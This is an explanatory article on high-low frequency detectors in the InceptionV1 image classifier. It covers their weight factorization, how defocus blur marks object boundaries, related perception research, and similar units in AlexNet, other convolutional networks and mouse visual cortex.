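The channel factors, H and L, are each a list of 192 numbers that gives every conv2d2 unit's share in one group. The spatial factors, S₁ and S₂, give the strength and sign of each group's influence at each position in each detector's window. The approximation uses only 492 numbers, so it can be accurate only if the weights have a very simple structure.

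The numbers in H and L must be zero or positive, while those in S₁ and S₂ can have either sign, so Schubert and colleagues call the method one-sided non-negative matrix factorization. Ordinary non-negative factorization allows no negative numbers, so it can't be used on weights that inhibit as well as excite. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) describes the general form, in which the data can have mixed signs and only one of the two factors has to be non-negative.

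To illustrate the method, suppose a detector has three positions and four inputs, two that respond to fine texture and two that respond to coarse texture.

| Position | Fine 1 | Fine 2 | Coarse 1 | Coarse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | −0.9 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The factorization gives H = (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0) with the spatial pattern (1, 0, −1), and L = (0, 0, 0.4, 0.3) with the pattern (−1, 0, 1). These four lists reproduce the table exactly.

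Without the rule against negative numbers, one component would be enough. The two spatial patterns are exact opposites, so the single list (0.9, 0.6, −0.4, −0.3) with the pattern (1, 0, −1) reproduces the same table. The real spatial factors are also close to mirror images, so an unrestricted method might well have merged the two groups into one measure of "high minus low". Keeping them apart makes each group easier to study. However, the researchers chose the number of factors, and a method set to find two will return two from any matrix, so getting two factors is weak evidence. It matters more that both factors have a clear meaning.

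Schubert and colleagues named them the HF-factor, for high frequency, and the LF-factor, for low frequency. They also repeated the analysis one layer further back, from the detectors to conv2d1. The table lists the five largest coefficients in each factor.

| Layer | HF-factor | LF-factor |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 |
| conv2d1 | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

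In both layers, the coefficients fall more steeply in the HF-factor than in the low-frequency one, so a few of the HF units stand out more. Coefficients can only be compared within a factor, because doubling every number in H and halving every number in S₁ would leave the product unchanged. The larger numbers in the HF column therefore do not mean that high frequencies matter more to the detectors.

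No unit dominates either group, and the smaller coefficients continue well beyond the top five. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) discuss such long tails in general and say they do not know how much of a circuit's behaviour the tails account for. Schubert and colleagues give no figure for how closely the two factors reproduce the detectors' weights.

### Testing the two factors

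A factor is a weighted group of units, so researchers can study its response as they would a single unit's. Feature visualizations show a generic fine pattern for the HF-factor and a generic coarse pattern for the LF-factor. They don't show whether each factor responds to a range of frequencies or only to one particular texture.

Schubert and colleagues measured tuning curves for the HF-factor and the LF-factor, using images that each contained a single frequency. They varied this frequency from one wave across the image to ten, and also rotated the pattern. The responses changed with frequency but changed little with the angle. Averaged over all angles, the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones.

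This result supports the view that the detectors' direction comes from the arrangement of their weights, since the inputs, as a group, respond about equally to all directions. Individual units in a group may still respond more strongly to certain angles, as long as the group covers them all. The rotation test was slightly imperfect because Schubert and colleagues made the patterns from cosine waves at right angles to each other, so the texture changed a little as it turned.

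The detectors can now be written as a short formula. Let HF(p) and LF(p) be the responses of the two factors at position p. Because the two spatial factors are nearly opposite, one set of weights S(p) is approximately enough for both:

detector output ≈ ReLU( sum over p of S(p) · (HF(p) − LF(p)) + b )

For a detector that responds to detail on the left, S is positive in the left column and negative in the right. Uniform texture produces little response, however fine it is, because the two columns cancel. Fine detail on the left and blur on the right make every term positive. Rotating the image by 180 degrees makes the same terms negative, so ReLU sets the output to zero. The formula therefore accounts for the directional responses in the detectors' tuning curves.

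### Limits of the weight analysis

The formula leaves out several steps of the real network. One is a bottleneck between conv2d2 and the detectors. As the layer sizes given by Szegedy and colleagues show, a 1×1 convolution first reduces the 192 conv2d2 channels to 96, and a 3×3 convolution then produces the 128 units of this branch, which include the detectors. No weight connects a conv2d2 unit directly to a detector. Schubert and colleagues worked with "expanded weights", which multiply the two sets together:

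W(p, d, c) = sum over k of V(p, d, k) · U(k, c)

Here k indexes the 96 intermediate channels, U holds the weights of the 1×1 convolution, and V holds those of the 3×3 convolution. Voss and colleagues recommend skipping bottlenecks in this way because a unit in such a narrow layer often responds to several unrelated things.

The equation has the same form as the factorization, with one part for channels and another for space. Schubert and colleagues accept that this architecture may partly explain why the two factors are so clean. But the bottleneck can't have forced the result, because a matrix with 54 rows never needs more than 54 factors and the bottleneck has 96 channels. It might still have made the detectors more likely to share inputs during training, but Schubert and colleagues also found similar factors in networks without this bottleneck.

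Expanded weights also ignore the nonlinear steps between the two layers, including the ReLU inside the bottleneck. The analysis of conv2d1 is less reliable because it ignores the ReLU of conv2d2 as well. Schubert and colleagues say that expanded weights give a reasonable idea of how an earlier unit would affect a later one if the units in between were active, but are not a great approximation of the network's behavior.

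Voss and colleagues give an example in which the approximation fails badly. Unit 345 in mixed3b responds to vertical boundaries and receives excitation from high-low frequency detectors of both polarities. Suppose a is the input to a detector for fine detail on the left, and −a is the input to the detector of opposite polarity. In the real network, the boundary unit adds ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a) to get |a|, but the linear approximation adds a and −a to get zero. As a result, conv2d2 unit 89 appears to have almost no effect on the boundary unit, even though unit 89 strongly affects the detectors that feed it.

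The analysis of the detectors themselves is more reliable because it covers one polarity at a time, so contributions do not cancel in this way. The tuning curves of the two factors are more reliable still, because they come from the responses of conv2d2 units to actual images. The estimates of how strongly each unit influences a detector remain approximate.

Some inputs already have a spatial direction. Unit 181 in conv2d2, for example, responds to a contrast between two textures. If unit 70 in mixed3a, one of the detectors, used this directional structure, the weights between the two units should form a solid positive stripe down the middle of the window. Instead, unit 181 excites and inhibits the detector in the same places as the rest of the HF-factor, with perhaps a slight positive bias overall. Schubert and colleagues suggest that it responds more strongly to high frequencies and contributes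 to the detector for that reason. They cite it as one of several inputs that the two-factor description does not fully capture.

The HF-factor and some of its units, such as conv2d2 unit 123, respond slightly to bright greens and magentas, which may explain the colours in the detectors' visualizations. By the formula above, a bright green area beside a dull one could push a detector towards firing even if the frequency does not change. Schubert and colleagues describe the colour response as slight but do not give its size. Researchers could measure it with test images that change colour at the boundary but keep the frequency constant.

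## Why does a meeting of sharp and blurred regions help a network find objects?

A lens brings only one distance into exact focus. When a photographer focuses on a bird, each point of the hedge behind it spreads over a small disc on the sensor, and the overlapping discs blur the hedge's detail. Sharpness therefore changes abruptly at the bird's outline, where the distance changes. Neighbouring patches that differ in sharpness often show surfaces at different distances, and such surfaces usually belong to different objects.

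### How distance becomes blur

The diameter of the disc depends on the width of the lens opening, or aperture (A), the focal length (f), the distance in focus (S1) and the distance of the object (S2). Light from one point of the object fills the aperture and then narrows to a point at a distance v₂ behind the lens. The sensor sits at v₁, where light from the focused distance comes to a point, so it cuts the narrowing cone where the cone is A · |v₂ − v₁| / v₂ wide. The lens equation, 1/f = 1/S + 1/v, converts the distances behind the lens into distances in front of it, and the diameter becomes

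c = A · (|S2 − S1| / S2) · f / (S1 − f)

In *Blur and the perception of depth at occlusions*, Zannoli, Love and colleagues use an equivalent formula for the human eye, with the pupil as the aperture.

Suppose a 50 mm lens with a 25 mm aperture focuses on a bird 2 m away, with a hedge at 10 m. Each point on the hedge blurs into a disc with a diameter of 25 · (8/10) · (50/1950), or about 0.51 mm. If the whole frame is 36 mm wide and is scaled down to 224 pixels across for InceptionV1, each pixel covers 0.16 mm and the disc is about 3 pixels wide. The table gives the same calculation for some variations.

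| Change to the example | Blur on the sensor | Blur in a 224-pixel picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 mm | 3.2 pixels |
| Background extremely far away | 0.64 mm | 4.0 pixels |
| Blurred object in front of the bird, at 1.11 m | 0.51 mm | 3.2 pixels |
| Aperture of 6.25 mm | 0.13 mm | 0.8 pixels |
| Lens, aperture and sensor all ten times smaller | 0.005 mm | 0.3 pixels |

Defocus is a low-pass filter, so it weakens the finest waves most. An evenly lit blur disc 3.2 pixels wide leaves a 16-pixel wave with about 95% of its contrast, an 8-pixel wave with 82%, a 4-pixel wave with 40%, and a 3-pixel wave with only 12%. The hedge's leaves would lose most of their fine texture, while the bird's feathers would keep theirs. Cropping the photograph around the bird before shrinking it makes the disc larger in pixels, which increases the difference between bird and hedge.

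The last two rows show that the cue disappears easily. Either a narrower aperture or a small camera with the same field of view reduces the blur to less than a pixel.

The same formula contains only the size of the difference between S1 and S2, so it gives equal blur for the hedge at 10 m and an object at 1.11 m. Blur alone can't show whether a surface is in front of the focused distance or behind it. Zannoli and colleagues explain that the border between the two surfaces can show which is nearer. The border belongs to the nearer surface and has the same blur, so a sharp border means that the sharper surface is in front, and a blurred border means that the blurrier one is. The rule fails only if the lens is focused midway between the two surfaces in dioptres (1 divided by the distance in metres), which is about 3.3 m away for surfaces at 2 m and 10 m.

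### Frequency and figure in human vision

People also use spatial frequency to decide which part of a picture is an object. Psychologists call the shape that appears in front the "figure" and the region that seems to continue behind it the "ground". Klymenko and Weisstein studied this in 1986 with ambiguous pictures, including the well-known drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces. Weisstein describes the experiment in *The Interaction of Sensory & Perceptual Variables* (1988), a final report to the US Air Force, which funded the work.

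The experimenters filled the regions of each picture with stripes of different frequencies, from 0.5 to 8 cycles per degree of the viewer's visual field. Neighbouring regions differed by one to four octaves, where an octave is a doubling of frequency. They then measured how much of the time viewers saw each region as the figure. The region with the finer stripes was the figure most of the time, and its share grew as the gap in frequency widened. The effect depended on relative frequency, so the same stripes could tend to be seen as figure beside a coarser pattern and as ground beside a finer one.

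In a follow-up, Brown and Weisstein measured how far in front the finer region appeared to be. They showed the two eyes slightly different views to create an impression of depth in the opposite direction, and adjusted the views until the two effects cancelled. The finer stripes appeared nearer, and the effect again depended on the difference in frequency. Stripes look wider from close up, so perspective would suggest that the coarser stripes were nearer. Viewers therefore probably weren't just treating the stripes as a surface seen at two distances.

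These patterns closely resemble the synthetic images that Schubert and colleagues used to test high-low frequency detectors, but coarse stripes are different from blurred ones. The viewers' perception also kept changing, and even the finer region sometimes looked like ground. Weisstein suggests that such instability may be normal when a picture contains only one cue to figure and ground.

### Blur and perceived depth

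Experiments with blurred textures come closer to ordinary photographs. In *The use of image blur as a depth cue*, Mather reports that people may see a sharp texture and a blurred one at different depths even without other depth cues. In *Blur Discrimination and its Relation to Blur-Mediated Depth Perception*, viewers looked at two random textures, one sharp and one blurred, on either side of a wavy vertical border. In some pictures the border was blurred too. The difference in blur alone was enough to determine which side appeared nearer.

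However, viewers often misjudge which side is nearer. Zannoli and colleagues review three studies with pictures of this kind, in which viewers had trouble using the border correctly. Many always chose the sharp texture as nearer, whatever the border looked like, and some always chose the blurred one. This was surprising because the differences in blur were easy to see.

Zannoli and colleagues suspected that the flat displays were partly responsible. Nine people looked with one eye at two simulated textured surfaces, about 31 cm and 50 cm away. In one condition, a computer drew the blur and showed everything on a single plane. In the other, a special display placed the surfaces at different focal distances, so the viewer's eye produced the blur. People correctly chose the nearer surface about 60% of the time when the computer drew the blur and a little over 80% when the eye produced it. They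 also did better with blur from the eye when the picture lasted only 0.3 seconds, which is too short to refocus deliberately.

Colour is part of the explanation. The eye bends light of different wavelengths by different amounts, which gives bright objects beyond the focused distance a faint blue fringe and nearer ones a red fringe. The fringes therefore indicate whether an object is nearer or farther than the focused distance, which the amount of blur alone does not. Zannoli and colleagues accept that people may have compared the blur of the two textures without using the border. They also excluded four other participants who could not do the task consistently, so the 80% figure may be high for people in general.

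Like the viewers with the flat display, an image classifier cannot change the blur by refocusing, because the blur is already part of the photograph. Training could still teach a network to use the border better than people do, since the information is in the pixels.

Researchers disagree more about how much blur contributes to depth perception in everyday viewing. *Blur and Disparity are Complementary Cues to Depth* (Held, Cooper and Banks, 2012) proposed that people rely on different cues in different parts of a scene. Binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' views, is precise near the point a person looks at but much less so elsewhere. Using a display with several focal distances, Held and colleagues found that blur was more precise than disparity away from that point, and that people relied on whichever cue was more informative.

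Vishwanath, in *The utility of defocus blur in binocular depth perception* (2012), objected that the experiment measured how well people distinguish amounts of blur, not how much depth they see. Maiello, Chessa and colleagues, in *The (In)Effectiveness of Simulated Blur for Depth Perception in Naturalistic Images* (2015), added that the blurrier target was always the farther one, which isn't true of real scenes. Langer and Siciliano tried to reproduce the result with simulated blur on a conventional display, but their viewers could not use the blur to judge depth away from the point of focus. This failure does not refute the original finding, because blur produced by the eye may convey depth even if simulated blur doesn't. *Defocus Discrimination in Video* describes the same difference for judging which side of a border is nearer, where simulated blur has a relatively weak effect.

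Maiello and colleagues also tested photographs of natural scenes, taken with a camera that records several focal distances at once. Four observers saw two circular patches from the same scene, one after the other, and chose the farther one. Sensitivity, on a scale where zero means guessing, was 1.56 when both patches were sharp. It fell to 1.22 when one patch had the blur appropriate to its distance, and rose to 2.14 when the patches were sharp but had disparity. Maiello and colleagues think the blur removed fine detail that people were using to judge perspective and size. The patches shared no border, so the experiment provides little evidence about blur as a sign of where one object ends.

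Together, the studies suggest that people easily notice a change in sharpness but often misjudge which side is in front. A network only needs to detect the change to locate an object's edge. Identifying which side contains the object is a separate problem. The sharper side is a good guess because photographers usually, but not always, focus on their subject.

### When the cue misleads

Frequency can also change within a single object, as it does between the MP3 player's brushed metal and shiny screen. Differences in depth can have the same effect. If the 50 mm lens above focuses on the nose of a dog 1 m away, the dog's hindquarters, 80 cm farther back, have a blur disc about 3.6 pixels wide, which is wider than the hedge's. Seen from the front, the sharp head covers part of the blurred body, so the frequency changes abruptly inside the dog's outline.

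The cue can also be missing at a real boundary, and not only between two objects with the same texture. In a landscape photographed through a narrow aperture, everything from the nearest fence to the hills may be sharp, so blur can't help, although a change of texture can still mark some boundaries, such as the one between a tree and the sky. Blur also doesn't help when the background is a plain wall, which has no fine detail to lose, but the contrast between a textured object and the smooth wall would still excite a detector.

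*High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives examples of the units firing where there is no object boundary but does not report how often this happens, so the cue's reliability on ImageNet photographs is unknown.

### Boundary detectors in mixed3b

The next layer, mixed3b, combines the cue with others. To find the units that depend most on the fifteen detectors, Schubert and colleagues took all the weights from the detectors to each of the 480 units in mixed3b and calculated their L2 norm:

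connection strength(u) = √( sum over detectors d and positions p of W(p, d, u)² )

Here W(p, d, u) is the weight from detector d, at position p in the window, to unit u. Squaring the weights makes excitation and inhibition count equally. Of the 20 units with the largest values, eight help detect some kind of boundary. The others mentioned by Schubert and colleagues respond to bumps and divots, to shapes like lines or curves, and to certain textures and patterns. For example, unit 365 detects an hourglass shape. Unit 276 responds to one texture surrounded by another, and also relies heavily on other inputs.

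Schubert and colleagues conclude that boundary detection is by far the main use of the detectors in this layer. Eight out of 20 makes it the largest use they identify, but the count alone doesn't justify "by far". The count would mean more if the article also gave the share of boundary detectors among all 480 units. The norm also measures the size of the weights, not how often the detectors fire, so a large weight from a detector that is rarely active may have less effect than a moderate weight from one that is often active.

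Unit 345, which responds to vertical boundaries, shows how the cues come together. Positive weights run down the middle of its window, and they connect it to four kinds of input:

- Edge detectors respond to a step in brightness.
- Colour-contrast units respond where one colour meets another.
- High-low frequency detectors respond to a change of texture or focus.
- End-of-line units respond where a line stops, as the planks of a fence seem to do where a person stands in front of them.

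Each kind of input fails in different circumstances. A shadow on a pavement produces a step in brightness but usually no change of texture. A grey bird against a grey hedge may barely differ from it in brightness or colour but differ clearly in focus. Adding the inputs lets one cue make up for another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each cue adds 0.5 when present and that the unit's constant b is −0.8. One cue gives −0.3, which ReLU turns into zero. Two cues give 0.2, and all four give 1.2. The unit would not respond to a single cue, but its response would grow with each cue from the second onward. Whether unit 345 needs two cues depends on its constant and on the usual size of its inputs, which Schubert and colleagues do not report.

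### Disregard of polarity

The boundary detectors respond in mostly the same way whichever side of a boundary is sharp. Unit 345 adds up high-low frequency detectors of both polarities, and Schubert and colleagues found the same pattern in three other object boundary detectors, units 376, 368 and 151. When they grouped the high-low frequency detectors by orientation, regardless of polarity, the weights within each group were very similar.

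It makes sense for a unit that marks where an object ends to respond whichever side is sharp. A sharp bird against a blurred background has detail to the right of its left edge and to the left of its right edge. A vertical boundary detector that required the detail to be on one particular side would find only one of these edges. It would also miss the edge of a blurred branch in front of the bird if the blur were on the wrong side.

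The drawback is that unit 345's output does not show which side is the object. Later layers may recover this from other cues, such as unit 376's stronger response to fur on one side. Some units in mixed3b may also preserve polarity, since Schubert and colleagues say only that later units "oftentimes" ignore it.

### Inhibition as a sign of continuity

High-low frequency detectors can also help the network recognise where an object continues. Unit 314 in mixed3b, a double boundary detector, responds to two boundaries in its receptive field. Some high-low frequency detectors excite it strongly at particular positions and angles, while others inhibit it. Schubert and colleagues interpret the inhibition as a check that the surface continues where a boundary might otherwise have been. As with unit 345, the angle of the boundary matters but its polarity doesn't.

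For example, a unit might need to respond to the two long sides of a narrow object such as a pencil, but not to a place where the pencil is cut in two. Detectors aligned with the long sides excite the unit and bring its total to 2. A detector for a boundary across the pencil has a weight of −1.5. Where the pencil is unbroken, that detector outputs 0 and the total stays at 2. At a cut where it outputs 1, the total falls to 0.5.

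Because ReLU outputs are never negative, an inhibitory detector lowers a unit's total input when it fires and adds nothing when it doesn't. The absence of firing is therefore only weak evidence of continuity. The detector also wouldn't fire between two equally smooth pencils placed end to end, so the unit would need inhibition from edge or colour-contrast detectors to detect that break.

According to Schubert and colleagues, the detectors continue to contribute to boundaries and continuity in mixed4a and later layers, where units respond to more complex shapes.

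### Evidence from weights and evidence from intervention

Everything above about how mixed3b uses the detectors is based on the weights and on what the units they connect respond to. The weights show that a detector raises unit 345's total whenever it fires at a position with a positive weight, but not how much worse the network would perform without that contribution.

The loss could be small because the cues overlap. Brightness or colour also changes across most boundaries between sharp and blurred regions. If those changes alone can activate unit 345, removing the frequency cue would weaken its response, but later layers could still detect the boundary. The detectors could still be essential for the less common objects that match their background in brightness and colour.

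An ablation experiment, in which researchers switch off selected units and measure what changes, could distinguish these possibilities. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports no such experiment, so its account of what the detectors contribute to finding objects is inferred from the connections between the network's units.

A suitable experiment would set the outputs of the fifteen units to zero, or to their average values, and run the network on photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. The outlines are necessary because InceptionV1 outputs only class scores, not boundaries. Researchers could measure how much unit 345's response falls along vertical outlines, and compare outlines where frequency changes but brightness and colour differ little with the rest. If Schubert and colleagues are right, the response should fall most along the outlines with little brightness or colour contrast.

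The experiment would also need a comparison, because removing any fifteen units from mixed3a might do some damage. Switching off fifteen other units with similar connection strengths to mixed3b would show how much of the effect is specific to the high-low family. The change in classification accuracy would be a separate result, and might be close to zero even if boundary detection got clearly worse, since a network can often recognise a dog from its fur and face without locating the dog's exact outline.

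## Do other networks and animal brains have such units?

Several other image classifiers have units similar to InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors, and many neurons in the visual cortex of mice share some of the detectors' properties. These findings make it less likely that the detectors are an accident of InceptionV1's design or training.

### Blur-contrast boundary units in AlexNet

The first description of such units came out of research on monkeys. In December 2019, three months before the Circuits thread began, Entezari and Bair's *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* described units in AlexNet that respond to boundaries between sharp and blurred regions. The paper calls them blur-contrast boundary units. AlexNet is older and simpler than InceptionV1, with five convolutional layers followed by three layers in which every unit receives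 input from the whole previous layer.

Entezari and Bair wanted to understand certain monkey neurons that respond most strongly to moderately blurred shapes. Nobody knew what these neurons prefer in natural scenes, because an experimenter can show an awake monkey only a limited number of pictures while recording from a neuron. Researchers can show a network far more pictures, and earlier research had found units in AlexNet with similar shape preferences.

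They started with the kind of pictures shown to the monkeys. From 51 simple shapes, each drawn at up to eight rotations, they made 362 bright figures on a darker background. They then produced each figure at seven levels of blur, from sharp to a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 32 pixels, which gave 2,534 pictures. In AlexNet's second convolutional layer, Conv2, 62% of the 256 units responded most strongly to a sharp shape, 10% to a shape with the most blur, and 28% to a shape with intermediate blur.

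A single strong response at a middle level could be a fluke, so Entezari and Bair set two further criteria. The looser one required a unit's average response at its best blur level to be higher than its averages for the sharpest and the most blurred shapes, and only 28 units met it. The stricter one required that average to be higher than every individual response to the sharpest and most blurred shapes, and seven units met it.

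Entezari and Bair ran 50,000 photographs through the network to see what these units respond to. Conv2 has a 27 by 27 grid of positions, so each unit produced about 36.5 million outputs, one for each patch of each photograph. They looked at the ten patches with the highest outputs and the ten with the lowest.

Most of the seven units respond to something simpler than a boundary. Unit 118, for example, responds most to patches that are out of focus everywhere. Only unit 41 is a blur-contrast boundary unit. Its ten best patches have a blurred or blank area at the lower left and fine texture at the upper right, and its ten worst have the reverse.

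Entezari and Bair measured the outputs before ReLU, so the worst patches show that swapping the two sides pushes the unit's output strongly negative. Photographs that only excite a unit can't show this. However, unit 41's best patches also tend to be lighter at the lower left, and its worst ones darker there, so brightness may contribute to its response.

### Why blurred shapes miss most of the units

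Blurring an entire shape is a poor way to find a unit that responds when one side is detailed and the other is blurred. The table shows this for a hypothetical unit whose output is the amount of detail on its left minus the amount on its right. It gives the unit's response to a shape whose sharp outline adds 1 to the amount of detail wherever it falls, and to the same shape after blurring has removed half of that detail.

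| Position of the outline | Sharp shape | Blurred shape |
|---|---|---|
| Left side only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right side only | −1 | −0.5 |
| Both sides | 0 | 0 |

The unit responds most to a sharp shape, so it looks like an ordinary edge detector that responds less to blurred shapes. Real units behaved this way too. Unit 115 responds most to sharp subjects at the lower left against blurred backgrounds, but any blurring of the test shapes generally reduced its responses, and it met neither criterion.

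Entezari and Bair therefore inspected the best and worst patches of all 256 units by eye. They judged 36 units (14%) to be primarily blur-contrast boundary units and another 16 (6%) to be secondarily so. They describe these judgements as subjective and say the field needs a quantitative criterion.

InceptionV1's fifteen high-low frequency detectors make up only about 6% of mixed3a, which also has 256 units. The gap may reflect a real difference between the networks, but Entezari and Bair also seem to have used a broader definition. Their unit 203 responds most strongly to small red targets beside a featureless whitish field, so its response probably depends on colour as well as frequency.

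The units seem to belong to the early and middle layers. Conv3 has them too, and a unit in Conv5 responds to blurred background surrounded by sharp forms, which could result from combining several boundary units. In the final layer, which has one unit for each class, 36 of the 1,000 units passed the strict criterion when tested with larger shapes, but none of them is a blur-contrast boundary unit. The objects in their classes, such as axolotls, Shetland sheepdogs and Granny Smith apples, are soft, furry or round. Entezari and Bair suggest that the earlier units help the network locate the object, a role similar to the one Schubert and colleagues later inferred from the weights in InceptionV1.

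### The comparison across architectures

Schubert and colleagues also found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet's second convolutional layer, Conv2. AlexNet is the best-supported case outside InceptionV1 because the two groups used different methods and Schubert and colleagues were not following up a study of monkeys. The receptive fields are also about the same size, up to 51 pixels in Conv2 and 43 pixels for the detectors in InceptionV1's mixed3a layer, and the two networks' input images are almost equally wide.

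Schubert and colleagues also found the detectors in InceptionV4, a later relative of InceptionV1, and in ResNetV2-50, which has a rather different design. In a ResNet, shortcut connections carry a block's input past its layers and add it to the block's output. Each match is a single unit, not a combination of units chosen to imitate one in InceptionV1. They report that each network has its own family of detectors covering all 360 degrees, although the exact angles vary.

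In all four networks the detectors appear between 29% and 33% of the way through, measured as the layer's index divided by the number of layers. This fits the idea that a network needs a few layers to measure texture before it can compare measurements from neighbouring places. The depths agree less precisely than these figures suggest, because AlexNet has so few layers that moving by one changes the depth by more than ten percentage points. Counting all eight of its layers would put Conv2 at 25%.

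The detectors seem to have similar inputs in different networks. Schubert and colleagues factorized the weights in AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and a version of ResNetV2-50, and each time found one high-frequency and one low-frequency group with nearly opposite spatial patterns. This analysis used InceptionV3 instead of InceptionV4. For these networks, the labels "high" and "low" are based on feature visualizations of the factors, whereas for InceptionV1 the researchers confirmed the labels with synthetic waves.

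A larger weakness of the comparison is that people chose the matching units by eye. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows examples next to the InceptionV1 units they most resemble, but does not report how many detectors each network has or how similar two unrelated units would look. It also does not list any networks in which a search failed. Running the same synthetic tuning test on every unit of a suitable layer in more networks would give counts that don't depend on visual judgment.

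Training data may matter as much as architecture. Schubert and colleagues found three candidates, down-up, left-right and up-down, in an AlexNet trained on Places, a dataset of photographs of scenes rather than objects. They call these approximate, and three directions don't make a full family. Places photographs also have the same lens blur and mixture of rough and smooth surfaces as ImageNet's. Training a network on computer-generated scenes with everything in focus would better test whether the detectors depend on the data. If they still appeared, differences in texture alone would be enough to produce them.

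### Transformers and newer networks

No one seems to have published a test of whether vision transformers have high-low frequency detectors. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and uses an operation called self-attention to let each patch draw on information from all the others. *Beyond Compression* (2026) examines how accessible different frequencies are in each layer of a vision model, but a layer can hold frequency information without having a unit that compares the frequencies on the two sides of a boundary.

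That paper also cites an argument that self-attention is a low-pass filter, which weakens high frequencies more and more with depth. The detectors could still exist, because self-attention mixes values from different patches, so the smoothing applies to changes from one patch to the next. A wave with a period of 8 pixels fits twice into a 16-pixel patch, and its strength can survive as one of the numbers that describe the patch. However, the smoothing would make it harder to locate the boundary between fine and coarse texture, so the early layers are probably the best place to look for the detectors.

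Gorton's study used newer interpretability tools, but it too examined InceptionV1. The evidence that high-low frequency detectors are common therefore comes only from convolutional networks of the 2010s, and whether current image models have them is an open question.

### Images made for individual mouse neurons

The closest known parallel in an animal comes from the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) set out to find what each neuron there responds to and which changes to an image leave its response high. They were not looking for frequency boundaries.

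Their method, the inception loop, is unrelated to the InceptionV1 network. On the first day, they showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs for half a second each. They recorded thousands of neurons at once with a microscope, using a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. Overnight, the researchers trained a model to predict each neuron's response to any picture and used it to design new pictures. On the second day, they showed the mice those pictures and recorded the same neurons.

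The model has three convolutional layers that all the neurons share and a separate set of output weights for each neuron. It also corrects for the mouse's eye movements, pupil size and running speed, all of which affect the recordings. Ding and colleagues tested it on 100 photographs that were not in its training data, and adjusted the scores for noise in the neural responses. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons, where 1 would mean a perfect prediction of everything except the noise.

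For each neuron they first generated the most exciting image, in much the same way as a feature visualization. They then generated 20 "varied exciting inputs", images that differ from each other as much as possible but still excite the neuron. The procedure minimised

average over i of max(0.85 − rᵢ/r_best, 0) − λ · (smallest distance between any two images)

Here rᵢ is the predicted response to image i, r_best is the predicted response to the most exciting image, and λ sets the weight given to variety. The first term is zero once every image reaches 85% of the best response. The second term rewards pixel-by-pixel distance between the two most similar images. Averaging the distance over all pairs instead could have produced a few tight clusters of images far apart from each other.

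The sets of images fell into several types. For some neurons, the 20 images were nearly identical, as expected for simple cells, which respond to stripes of one orientation with the light and dark parts in fixed places. For a few, the stripes shifted from image to image, as expected for complex cells, which respond to stripes regardless of their exact position. Many others combined the two in an unfamiliar way. One part of the receptive field always contained the same pattern, while the other part contained what looked like different pieces cut from one sheet of texture.

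### Two parts of one receptive field

Ding and colleagues call this arrangement bipartite invariance, and they tested it by building images directly from the description:

image = V · texture crop + F · most exciting image

V and F are masks that cover separate parts of the receptive field. Inside V, the image shows a random crop from a sheet of texture that the researchers optimised for the neuron. Inside F, it always shows the same part of the neuron's most exciting image. For comparison, they also made images with texture crops across the entire receptive field.

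The table gives the average responses of living neurons to these images and several others.

| Images shown to the mice | Response |
|---|---|
| Varied exciting inputs | 75% of the response to the most exciting image |
| Most exciting image with the fixed part masked | 74% of the response to the most exciting image |
| Most exciting image with the shift-tolerant part masked | 33% of the response to the most exciting image |
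| Fixed pattern plus texture crop | 86% of the response to the varied inputs |
| Texture crops everywhere | 31% of the response to the varied inputs |
| Random alterations of the most exciting image | 55% of the response to the varied inputs |
| Photographs similar to the most exciting image | 63% of the response to the varied inputs |

The model had predicted at least 85% for the varied exciting inputs, somewhat above the measured 75%, which is still a strong response. The random alterations and the similar photographs were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, but excited the neurons much less, so the varied inputs did not work simply by being slightly altered copies of that image.

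Images with one fixed part and one shift-tolerant part produced almost as strong a response as unrestricted images, but images with texture everywhere did not. Masking either part lowered the response, so both matter. The measured drop is probably an underestimate, because the masks' soft edges left some of the masked part visible.

Two-part receptive fields could be an artifact of microscope recordings that merged the signals of two neighbouring neurons. To test this, Ding and colleagues repeated the analysis with electrical recordings from six other mice. They found similar receptive fields, and the result did not depend on how much the signals of different neurons seemed to be mixed. Unnoticed eye movements could also make a neuron appear to tolerate shifts, but models trained only on trials with small eye movements gave the same results.

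Most of the replayed images targeted neurons with more varied sets than usual. But in five of the mice, the researchers picked neurons at random from the about 79% whose responses were reliable and well predicted, and the results held for those neurons too.

### Frequency differences in the mouse model

The link to high-low frequency detectors comes from a second group of results, which Ding and colleagues obtained from the model rather than from living neurons. They used 1,200 randomly selected neurons from six mice.

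They first compared the frequencies of the two parts. The parts are too small and irregular for a reliable Fourier transform, so the researchers made a second version of each two-part image, in which more of the texture replaced the fixed pattern. If the second version has a higher median frequency, the texture must be finer than the pattern it replaced. By this measure, about 76% of neurons preferred higher frequencies in the shift-tolerant part, and about 5% preferred the opposite.

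The image generator smooths every step, which might have distorted the frequencies. Ding and colleagues checked this by applying the same procedure to simulated simple and complex cells, and the two parts differed only marginally. The bias in the mouse neurons is therefore unlikely to come from the procedure.

The effect is much weaker in photographs. Predicted responses tended to rise with the frequency in the shift-tolerant part for about 65% of neurons, and to fall with the frequency in the fixed part for 79%. But the median correlations were only 0.09 and −0.14, so frequency alone is a poor predictor of how strongly a neuron will respond to an ordinary patch of a photograph.

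To test whether the two parts line up with objects, the researchers took more than a million crops from photographs of birds with hand-drawn outlines. For each neuron, they compared the 100 crops with the highest predicted responses to 100 random ones, leaving out crops with no boundary. The division between the two parts matched the bird's outline significantly better in the high-response crops for 51% of neurons, and worse for about 5%.

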